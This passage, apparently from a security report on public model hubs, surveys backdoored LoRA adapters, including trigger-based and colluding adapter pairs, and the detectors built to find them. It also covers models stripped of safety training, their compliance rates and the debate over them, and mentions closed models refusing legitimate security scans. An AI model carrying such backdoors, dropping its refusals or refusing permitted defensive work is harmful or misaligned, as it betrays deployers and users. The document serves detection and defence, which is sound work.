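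The lack of a real case is only weak evidence of safety, because few people have looked. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, knew of no earlier study dedicated to backdoors in adapters on public hubs. Victims would also struggle to notice a backdoor. Malware starts processes and opens network connections that monitoring software can log, whereas a backdoored model just gives a bad answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls traditional detection methods "largely ineffective" against this kind of behaviour. On the other hand, attackers may have easier options. A password stealer works on anyone who runs it, while a backdoor works only if someone uses the adapter and the attacker can get the trigger into its input.

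### Why malware scanners miss backdoors

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the data. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can start other programs. Safetensors, the main replacement, stores only each matrix's name, dimensions and numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. A scanner can search a pickle file's instructions for dangerous commands and known malware, but it can miss a disguised payload. Ali discovered what the supposed LoRA files did by watching them load, and warns against relying only on scanners that read a file without running it.

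Neither malware scanning nor the Safetensors format stops a backdoor in a LoRA's weights. The backdoor consists of particular values in the matrices A and B, and a clean adapter has the same kind of values in the same places. No single number is malicious, so a malware scanner has no pattern to search for, and Safetensors stores a backdoored matrix unchanged, as it would any other.

A safe format doesn't stop all malicious code, because it protects only the file that uses it. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a separate script. Some uploaders also ask users to switch on an option that runs the uploader's own code. The loading software can have flaws too. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, described one in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters. Two of PEFT's setup routines opened supporting files without the safe-loading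 step that the library uses elsewhere. The notice rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. A month earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, researchers had found three ways around the check meant to stop custom code in Hugging Face's library for image models.

### What backdoors have done in the laboratory

Lelle trained adapters to sort prompts into harmless ones and "injections", which are attempts to hijack an AI system. A developer might download such an adapter to protect an application. When Lelle poisoned a few per cent of the training data, the adapter let through every injection that began with a certain phrase. It still scored 95.7% on the ordinary test, the same as a version trained on clean data, so a user who repeated that test would not have detected the backdoor.

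Backdoored adapters can perform their advertised tasks better than clean ones. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) added backdoors to four existing adapters, and two then scored slightly higher on their own tasks than the originals. This takes some effort because attack strength and useful performance tend to interfere with each other during training, according to *JailbreakLoRA*, another laboratory study.

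Merging adapters does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *LoRATK* (2025), researchers trained a backdoor adapter once and merged it into several useful adapters without further training. The merged adapters kept both their original skills and the backdoor. An attacker could therefore take popular adapters from a hub and republish infected versions with almost no effort.

Compression does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) tested 75 backdoored adapters on five language models. Without any defence, the backdoors worked on an average of 97% of inputs that contained their trigger. Storing the weights at lower precision barely changed this, so a compressed copy of a model will probably keep the original's backdoor. Further training on clean examples cut the average to 9%, but one set of Llama 3 backdoors still worked about half the time. After that training, those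 models also complied with 52% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 3%.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports an attack in which each file is harmless alone. The researchers trained two adapters, one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for maths. Each improved the model at its own task and left its refusals intact. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced a harmful answer on the AdvBench set of harmful requests. With both loaded, the model complied with 100% of them according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. Llama 3 reached 98.2%. The effect was weaker on a second, harder set of requests, probably because the researchers had trained on AdvBench. They ran everything offline and did not upload any of the harmful adapters.

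The attack needs no trigger phrase. In a simplified picture, a model keeps refusing until its weights have moved one unit in a certain direction. Two adapters that each move the weights 0.6 units pass a safety test separately, but together they move them 1.2 units, which is enough to stop the refusals. The team's measurements roughly fit this picture, since refusal stayed strong with either adapter alone and collapsed with both. Checking the weights did not help much, because the two adapters scored between a benign adapter and a harmful one, with no clear gap.

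The number of possible combinations makes it hard for a hub to screen adapters. With 10,000 adapters, checking each one alone takes 10,000 tests, checking every pair takes 49,995,000, and checking every group of three takes about 167 billion. At one minute per test, the pairs would need 95 years of machine time and the groups of three about 317,000 years. *Colluding LoRA* concludes that exhaustive checking is infeasible, which is clearly right for groups of three or more. A rich hub could afford to test every pair, and it would have fewer than 49,995,000 to test because adapters combine only if they share a base model.

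The attacker also has to get people to load the right pair. Combining either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter did not produce the collapse. *Colluding LoRA* suggests that an attacker might present the adapters as a matching set or use their model cards to recommend loading them together. Reviewers could therefore start with the combinations that model cards recommend. They could also test published merges, because a merge is a single file and any harmful combination inside it is already active.

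File-by-file review is still worth doing, but approving two adapters separately does not show that they are safe together.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

The kind of detector that requires the least compute examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It also works without guessing the trigger, which makes it attractive for a hub with thousands of files to check. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor leaves a simple trace in the weights because it is a simple rule (when the trigger appears, give this response).

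Mathematically, an adapter's correction BA is a sum of independent patterns, at most as many as its rank, and each has a strength called a singular value. If one pattern dominates, the correction is concentrated. The detector measures this with

share of the strongest pattern = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

and with entropy, which is high when the strength is spread evenly. For two invented adapters of rank 4:

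| | Strengths | Share of the strongest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Concentrated | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The detector also records the size of the strongest pattern, the overall size of the correction, and how many extreme values it contains. It computes all five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer of the model, giving 20 numbers per adapter. A standard statistical model then learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a backdoor.

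An early version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for one Llama model, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. It reported 97% accuracy and false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean adapters. The revised study built a set of 500 for each of three model families and tested each detector on 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

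The test was easier than screening a hub would be. The researchers made the adapters themselves, and the backdoored test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the detector's training set. The clean test adapters came from four data sets also represented in that training set. The result shows that the detector can recognise new examples of attacks it was trained on. Public adapters vary far more in purpose, rank and training settings.

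A new base model requires a new detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the most informative statistic differed between the three model families, and each family needs its own labelled collection of adapters. Lelle tried a simpler test, which compared how much an adapter changed different parts of the model, and it also worked less well when the base model changed. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-weight version, the chance that a random backdoored adapter scored higher than a random clean one fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing all three backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagging all three clean adapters of rank 32. The settings file gives the rank, so a hub could keep a threshold for each rank, but it would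 need clean examples to set them.

An attacker who tries to evade detection can reduce a detector's accuracy more than a change of model does. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* tested its stealthy adapters against PEFTGuard, an established detector that also works from weights. PEFTGuard labeled every adapter clean, including the backdoored ones. A detector that follows the model's internal calculations did better, but it caught only 22% to 89% of the backdoored adapters, depending on the task. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker is not trying to evade their method, and they leave resistance to evasion as an open problem.

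### Looking for a backdoor in behaviour

The alternative is to run the model and try to provoke it. Lelle's behavioural test puts each of 21 phrases in front of a set of injections and records how often the adapter then calls them harmless. It computes the average rate over all the phrases and

gap = highest rate for any phrase − average rate

For a clean adapter, the highest rate was 0.02 and the average was near zero, a gap of 0.02. For a strongly backdoored one, the highest rate was 1.00 and the average was 0.30, a gap of 0.70. A large gap indicates that one phrase has an unusual effect, while a high average indicates that many phrases do.

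The test did well when the list contained something close to the trigger. Lelle's trigger was a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The adapter had learned to react to almost any RFC, so a tester who tried a different one would still have found the backdoor. Similarly structured citations of other standards had little effect. On 30 backdoored and four clean adapters, the test made no mistakes when the list included any RFC. Without one, it caught 25 of the 30 backdoors by the gap and 26 by the average, missing only backdoors that did not work reliably.

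Lelle then trained backdoors with a longer trigger made mostly of common English words. When the list had nothing similar to the trigger, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it could not tell them apart. The average clearly flagged only two of the three. An attacker who has seen the list can choose a trigger unlike anything on it.

The behavioural test transferred better to new base models than Lelle's weight test did. The thresholds from the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on a few adapters for a Llama model. In the Llama adapters, however, the backdoor responded to a different part of the trigger, the opening word "per". It was also set off by a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory", which Lelle had included as a harmless control. A phrase list therefore has to cover whatever each model might pick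 up. The test is also easier on a classifier, where the wrong answer is known, than on a general chatbot, where the tester has to guess both the trigger and what the backdoor makes the model do.

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) screens image adapters by trying every token in the vocabulary, so there is no need to guess the trigger. It measures how strongly the adapter reacts to each token, without generating images, and flags the adapter if a few tokens stand out. A scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds once the model is loaded. *TokenScanner* detected 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters, including all 240 that used the method from *When LoRA Betrays*, a study of backdoors disguised as ordinary image adapters. The trigger, or part of it, was among the five most suspicious tokens in 99.4% of cases, so a reviewer would know what to test next.

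Liu and Zhang's false-alarm rate is the most informative, because they measured it on 840 popular adapters that strangers had made and shared. The scan flagged 92 of them (10.95%). The study treats all 840 as harmless, so any real backdoor among the 92 counted as a false alarm. A stricter threshold roughly halved the false-alarm rate to 5.24%, but detection fell to 84.29%. All the tests used one family of image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

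Obidov and Guo's method leaves the adapter in use and checks each request. It watches the small set of numbers that matrix A produces for every token. With an ordinary prompt these stay fairly even, and a trigger tends to make them jump at one or two tokens. The method scores the jump as

spike = M × ln(1 + M / average)

where M is the largest reading in the prompt. Four readings of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.69, and 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 6.26. The software watches the 5% of places in the model where ordinary prompts give the steadiest scores, and it rejects a request if the combined score is far above normal. Setting it up takes 40 ordinary prompts and about 12 seconds, and each check takes about 30 milliseconds.

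The check stopped 98.49% of requests with triggers and let through 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly refuse about 340, which may be too many for a busy product but acceptable for a sensitive one. The check needs A as a separate file, so it cannot be used on a finished merge without changes. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that attackers could try to design backdoors that evade it.

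| Detector | Tested on | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 150 backdoored and 150 clean laboratory adapters | 100% | 0% |
| Phrase list close to the trigger (Lelle) | 30 backdoored and 4 clean laboratory adapters | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| Phrase list with nothing similar (Lelle) | The same 34 | 83–87% | 0 of 4 |
| Vocabulary scan for image adapters (Liu and Zhang) | 840 backdoored laboratory adapters and 840 public ones | 96.55% | 10.95% |
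| Check on each request (Obidov and Guo) | 12,475 requests with triggers and 12,475 without, on 75 adapters | 98.49% | 3.41% |

The perfect scores come from small samples. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the result in each of the three model families, could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. If it raises none on only four clean adapters, the actual rate could be above 50%.

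### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 adapters, 10 of them have backdoors, and a detector catches 95% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The number of flags is

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209

If 10 of the screened adapters were backdoored, only 9.5 of the 209 flagged adapters, or 4.5%, would be backdoored. The figure of 10 is invented, since nobody knows how many backdoored adapters there are. If there are fewer, the share is lower.

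| Detector | Bad adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| Liu and Zhang's rates | 9.7 | 1,093.9 | 0.9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 95% and 2%, then a second test with the same rates | 9.0 | 4.0 | 69% |

Improving detection from 95% to 100% would add half an adapter to the first row. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would remove 190 wrong accusations, so a hub should care more about false alarms. A second test helps a great deal if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Combining a weight test with a behavioural one is therefore sensible, although some unusual but benign adapters might fail both.

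By the same arithmetic, a flag is a good reason to inspect a file more closely but a poor reason to remove it automatically. In the first row, a hub that deleted everything flagged would punish about 21 honest uploaders for each attacker. Among the adapters that the detector passes, about one in 20,000 would be backdoored, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. That reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the detector can find.

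### What hubs and deployers can be expected to do

It is fair to hold hubs to a high standard on malicious code, because the attacks are real and the remedies work. A hub can hold back a new file until its scans have finished, which would have helped with the fake Qwen2 model if a scan that was still queued had caught it. It can block downloads of a flagged file while someone reviews it. It can also load pickle files in isolation and watch what they do, or stop accepting them for new uploads, since an adapter only needs to store numbers and settings. These measures would delay honest uploaders a little. Checking for names that imitate well-known publishers would address both the fake Privacy Filter and PoisonGPT.

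Automatic conversion to Safetensors also helps, but the converter itself needs protection. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer showed how to impersonate Hugging Face's conversion bot and replace other people's models.

No existing method can guarantee that an upload is free of backdoors, so it would be unreasonable to demand that guarantee from a hub. A hub could still use weight tests to choose files for closer examination. Hugging Face receives roughly 2,500 models a day, so a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about 50 false alarms, which a small team could put through a second test. At Liu and Zhang's rate, there would be about 270. Hubs are also well placed to build the labelled collections that weight detectors need for each popular base model, since they have the files and the computing power. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents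 its research as groundwork for a practical scanner, so better tools may follow. A hub that publishes scan results should give the detector's name and version and avoid a plain "safe" badge, which users would take to cover far more than the test did.

Deployers know two things that a hub does not: which files they will combine and what the result will be used for. They can reasonably be expected to:

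- load only Safetensors files, keep the loading software up to date, and refuse repositories that require them to run a script or enable custom code;
- open anything else on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network access;
- test the exact combination they will use, with the same adapters, multipliers and precision, and compare its refusals and accuracy with those of the base model alone;
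- include test phrases that an outsider could get into their own system, such as text in an email or a web page;
- keep adapters separate from the base model if they want to check requests as Obidov and Guo do;
- save the results with the file hashes, which will matter if a dispute over liability for a missed backdoor ever arises.

Deployers should also limit what the model can do. If a model can draft a payment but a person has to approve it, an undetected backdoor can do much less damage. For the most sensitive jobs, deployers can avoid strangers' adapters altogether and train their own on data they trust, so they don't have to search someone else's weights for a trigger. This may not take much data, since Lelle's injection classifier needed only 546 clean training examples.

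## Recognising a model whose safety training has been removed

Anyone can remove a model's safety training by retraining it, editing its weights or merging it with a model that no longer refuses requests. Free software can do the editing in a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for one large Chinese model at about $1,200.

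Uploaders usually advertise that they have removed a model's safety training, but reviewers still need a way to recognise these models. Some uploaders don't mention the removal, others advertise one they didn't do properly, and a merged model can include a parent whose safety training was removed without the deployer knowing. Reviewers can check the model's label, its lineage and its answers to harmful requests, but each of these can mislead.

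### Labels

Uploaders who want people to find their models use words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" usually means that someone has edited the weights so that the model no longer refuses. Searching for such words is the quickest check. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for eighteen terms and found 8,608 language-model repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. The terms included "unlock" and "roleplay", so some of those models may never have lost any safety training.

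A word search also misses uploads whose pages contain no mention of the removed safety training. When Lin and colleagues tested this method on models whose status they had already established, it classified only 74% correctly. Hugging Face's content notice is an even weaker guide, since it appeared on just 16.5% of the models they identified as uncensored.

The uploader's account can help identify these models. In Sokhansanj's collection, twenty accounts served 85.8% of the tracked downloads, few enough for a reviewer to remember. But some of the largest redistributors also convert ordinary models, so the account name alone doesn't prove that a particular file has had its safety training removed.

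A model's label can also be wrong about how the model was edited. Abliterlitics, a community project, examined 23 edited versions of one small Google model. One was mislabelled, several were identical to each other, and the most downloaded version was the most damaged.

### Lineage

When a model's page doesn't mention safety, the model's parents and training data may still indicate whether its safety training was removed. Lin and colleagues used this idea to search for such models automatically. They collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 related data sets from Hugging Face and drew a graph with an arrow from each model or data set to whatever people had made from it. They then labelled 2,436 of the models, half uncensored and half moderated, along with 171 data sets, and trained a neural network to label the rest.

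The network turns the text of each page into a list of numbers, h. For a given model it then computes a new list from those of its neighbours in the graph:

h′ = Σ αᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ describes neighbour u, W is a table of learned weights, and αᵤ is the learned importance of that neighbour. If a model's page contains nothing about refusals but lists a training set full of harmful examples, the data set's description feeds into the model's own, and the network can classify the model as uncensored.

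The method flagged 11,598 models. It was right on 98.9% of the labelled ones, compared with 85% for a language model that read each page by itself. However, the team had not run those models, so the labels came from claims on their pages. The 98.9% figure measures how well the method recovers uploaders' descriptions, not how the models behave.

The network wrongly flagged a small Meta model with proper safety training because its page carried a general warning about unpredictable output, as many pages do. It also made mistakes when a page had neither a description nor any declared parent models, which is common on Hugging Face.

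A model that lacks safety training may never have had any. The most downloaded model on the team's list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, which never had any moderation. The difference may not matter to a deployer choosing a model for customers, since both kinds will answer harmful requests, but it matters a great deal to a moderator who is about to accuse an uploader of removing a model's safety training.

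Knowing that one parent of a merged model has had its safety training removed isn't enough to predict how the merged model will behave. Lin and colleagues tested a merged model that answered 58% of harmful requests, while its parents answered 85% and 47%. In Sokhansanj's tests, by contrast, the most compliant model was a merge that refused less often than one of its parents.

### Testing the model against its original

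The most direct evidence comes from putting the same harmful requests to the upload and to the model it came from, with the same settings, and computing

change = share that the upload answers − share that the original answers

It is easy to choose the wrong original model. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to a sample of models made in different ways, and to their immediate parent models.

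| How people made the model | Upload answered | Parents answered | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful or refusal-free data | 77.6% | 20.6% | +57.0 |
| Editing the weights | 68.0% | 12.5% | +55.5 |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% | +3.4 |
| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% | −3.8 |

The merges and compressed copies answered about as many harmful requests as the other models. But a reviewer who compares them only with their parent models will see little change, because most of the parents had already stopped refusing such requests or had never refused them. The reviewer therefore has to trace the lineage back to the version that the original developer released.

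Even the unmodified model may refuse very little. Sokhansanj tested five unmodified models. Four complied with at most 18% of unsafe requests, but the fifth, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a much more powerful Chinese model and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but they also had early experience with advanced cyber capabilities in their company's own systems. A derivative of such a model could show little change from the original and still answer almost anything, so a reviewer should report the compliance rates of both models as well as the difference.

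The wording of the requests also affects how often a model complies. In a benchmark described below, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. If the reviewer words the requests differently for the two models, the reviewer could mistake the effect of the wording for a partial removal of safety training.

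The grading method also affects the result. Sokhansanj judged 300 answers by hand and compared these judgments with those of five AI graders. The best grader agreed on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time, and the worst 68.3%. Lin and colleagues instead counted every answer as compliance unless it contained one of 227 stock refusal phrases. This method is fast, but it counts gibberish as compliance and misses cases where the model opens with a refusal and then provides the content.

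Careless editing can damage a model enough that it produces gibberish. About 3% of the answers from Sokhansanj's modified models were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. Subtler damage may not show up on a general test. One popular edited model with 27 billion weights scored within a point of its original on a broad test of knowledge, but about six points lower on a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions. A model that agrees to everything but gives wrong answers is less useful to a criminal and a poor choice for an honest user. A reviewer should therefore measure a model's accuracy on harmless tasks as well as its compliance.

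Four groups have published compliance tests of stripped models.

| Test | Stripped or uncensored models | They complied with | Unmodified models complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 84 | 69.3% | 23.1% (22 models) |
| Sokhansanj | 20 | 80.0% | 19.2% (5 models) |
| Orr | 6 | 96–100% | Almost nothing |
| Counter-terrorism benchmark | 2 | 89% and 100% | No separate average |

Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, used a public tool to remove the safety training from six well-known models, then put 110 dangerous requests to each. One went from refusing every request to refusing none, so strong safety training gave it no protection. Orr's company, Alice, sells AI safety services and has an interest in alarming results, though the other tests point the same way. The lower averages come from models uploaded by strangers, which vary in quality. Sokhansanj's sample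 of twenty favoured large and recent models from each family, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to all 8,608 repositories.

A short test is enough to spot a thoroughly stripped model. If a model answers 40 of 50 harmful requests, its true answer rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If the original model answers 9 of 50, its true rate is probably between 10% and 31%, far below the stripped model's range. But 50 requests are too few to rank stripped models or to detect weakened refusals on a single subject.

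### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of these models differ by a factor of more than two, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Who counted, and when | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6,000 | NPR, May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated |
| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with one popular tool |
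| 8,608 | Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Language models with any of eighteen terms in their name, tags or page |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues, July 2025 | Language models that the graph method classified as uncensored |
| Over 15,000 | A public catalogue of stripped models | Edited and retrained models, with every repack |

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and Sokhansanj both relied on what uploaders wrote. Stokel-Walker counted only models with certain tags. Sokhansanj also searched the text of each model's page and used a longer list of words, which explains how that earlier count could be larger. Lin and colleagues included models whose pages don't mention the removal of safety training, and others that never had safety training.

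Most of the models in the larger totals are repacks, or compressed copies. Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 were repacks and 2,951 were models that people had trained, edited or merged. If repacks make up the same share of the catalogue, its 15,000 entries come from fewer than 4,000 distinct models. The larger figure is relevant to a hub that has to moderate every file, while the smaller one is a better guide to how often people remove a model's safety training.

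The growth in abliterated models is clearer than their total number. NPR reported that the number on Hugging Face had grown tenfold from about 600 in 2024. Even 15,000 would be only about 0.5% of the site's 3 million models. Sokhansanj's repositories had a total of 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model. One person may download the same model many times, so these figures don't show how many people downloaded the models.

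### What stripped models would tell a terrorist

The best-known test of these models on a single kind of harm is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, published its first results in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal, in July 2026. His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the team had listed, and each request had a harmful, neutral or benign stated purpose. Each model got one attempt at each request, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick it.

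Two of the 27 were models with their safety training removed, which outsiders had published on ordinary hubs. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Ordinary models did badly as well. Across the whole group, only 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% were what Hadley calls hedged compliance, in which the model warns that the request is dangerous but answers it anyway. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection and planning operations.

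To test the common objection that terrorists could find the same information with a search engine, the team ran equivalent web searches and graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of responses gave real help beyond what the searches had found. Fifteen models produced at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Hadley treats all the figures as lower bounds, since a real user would rephrase a refused request and try again. That is fair for how often the models would comply, but the figures don't necessarily understate the danger, because someone who has the instructions still needs materials, skill and time. The result for stripped models comes from only two models, though it agrees with the other tests.

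### What people have actually done with them

Nobody can measure most use of stripped models, because people run them on their own computers, but some use is visible on websites. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored AI and identified the models behind 65, partly by watching network traffic. Fifty-two of the sites used at least one open uncensored model. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both.

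The team classes all the sexual role-play as malicious, which is too broad because much of it is fiction for adults, though some is plainly abusive. One service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly supplied role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse.

On three underground forums, the team found 32 posts about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots that others sell. Among 229 open-source programs that used such models, the team judged only 14 malicious. Most of the 229 were chat tools that people run at home for harmless purposes.

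The evidence on violence and serious cybercrime is anecdotal. NPR relays a report that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone advised a user who wanted to make scam calls to try a tool that removes refusals. Neither story shows that a model stripped of its safety training helped anyone commit a crime.

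Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is more systematic. It lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But it covers AI of every kind, and Hadley doesn't say how many cases involved a model whose safeguards had been removed. People have also planned violence with ordinary chatbots, so the whole total can't be attributed to missing safeguards.

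Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is a reasonable point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

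Some scholars of terrorism doubt that generative AI will change much, because terrorists tend to choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees about what terrorists choose but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model without its safety training, running on a private computer, fits that description well. His argument works best for small models. He admits that the largest ones need more powerful hardware than an individual has at home, so the models easiest to use in private are generally not the most capable.

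### The case for unrestricted models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the tools that remove refusals, makes the broadest case. He told NPR that AI is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that some criminals will use any tool. His deeper, political objection is that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

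Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counter-terrorism centre, questions the comparison with a search engine because he has watched models stripped of their safety training respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement. He worries about the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering one to everybody on a public site is different.

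These replies are good on harm, but they don't answer the political objection. Most users live with limits that a few companies set, and neither man proposes another way to set them. But anyone can already run an ordinary open-weight model without a company's permission, which addresses part of Weidmann's concern.

Security researchers complain that cautious models refuse legitimate work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that two leading closed models refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program for weaknesses. It adds that Hugging Face had the same trouble while defending itself against an accidental attack from OpenAI, and turned to the Chinese model GLM 5.2. A related letter, *when guardrails go wrong*, cites that episode as proof that open models make defence easier.

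The GLM 5.2 episode is good evidence that over-cautious safeguards can hurt defenders. But GLM 5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model with its safety training intact, so the episode supports open weights and better-judged refusals more than removing refusals altogether. Developers can also give vetted defenders special access. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, and Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, small firms and volunteers may not qualify, and they are the most likely to turn to a model whose safety training has been removed.

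商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety training removed. The model is meant for offensive security work and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, fears a grey market in such models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that an American company is selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight.

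The operator of a paid service can at least keep some limits, watch for abuse and drop a customer, which nobody can do once people have downloaded a file. The needs of professional testers are therefore a better argument for supervised services than for anonymous downloads.

Researchers and police have uses for stripped models too. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that they can help catch criminals, and Hunter said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Hadley's team needed two of them to learn how a model behaves without safeguards. Hadley wants developers to try to strip their own models before release and publish the results, and he knew of no developer of a major open-weight model that had done so. Such tests would show how easily the safeguards can be removed and give reviewers a published score for the original model to compare with an upload's.

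## Deciding which uploads a hub should restrict or remove

A reviewer may find that a model has lost its safety training, or that an adapter reproduces a real person's face, and still not know whether a public hub should host the upload. Hugging Face bans certain content and purposes but has no specific ban on removing safety training. It also reserves the right to act on anything else that concerns it, so many cases depend on its moderators' judgement.

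### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded no change to it between May and October 2026. The policy's list of restricted content, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, includes sexual content made without explicit consent or used for harassment, any sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, and other people's private information. Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

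Much of this wording suits a picture or a post better than a model. An adapter that reproduces an actress's face is a few megabytes of numbers, and there is no sexual content until somebody uses it to generate some. The hacking clause fits models better because it covers what an upload is designed to do.

Before publishing anything, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use the upload to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this duty for all account holders after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had found Australians downloading models from hubs and using them to make such material, including depictions of real children. The company now has to enforce the duty whenever it learns of a breach. The duty is broader than the bans because it covers what other people could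 do with a model, whatever its maker intended. But it does not cover sexual images of adults, and the clause does not specify which steps are appropriate.

Hugging Face can also act where no specific rule applies. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allowed it to remove content "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern, and ConductAtlas found the same standard in the terms it captured in 2026.

### What the hub can do about an upload

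Removal is one of several options. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the actions Hugging Face may take after reviewing a report. The table below adds gating and making a repository private, two settings the hub can ask an uploader to turn on.

| Measure | What changes | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the uploader for changes | Whatever the uploader agrees to | Everything, if the uploader refuses |
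| "Not for All Audiences" label | Visitors see a warning | Download the files |
| Unranking | The upload becomes harder to find | Download it if they have the link |
| Gating | Users must identify themselves or accept conditions | Download it once they have done so |
| Making the repository private | Only the owner and the owner's organisation can see it | Use it within that group |
| Disabling or removing | Nobody can download it from that page | Use the copies they already have |
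| Suspending the account | The uploader loses access to everything they host there | Try again under another name |

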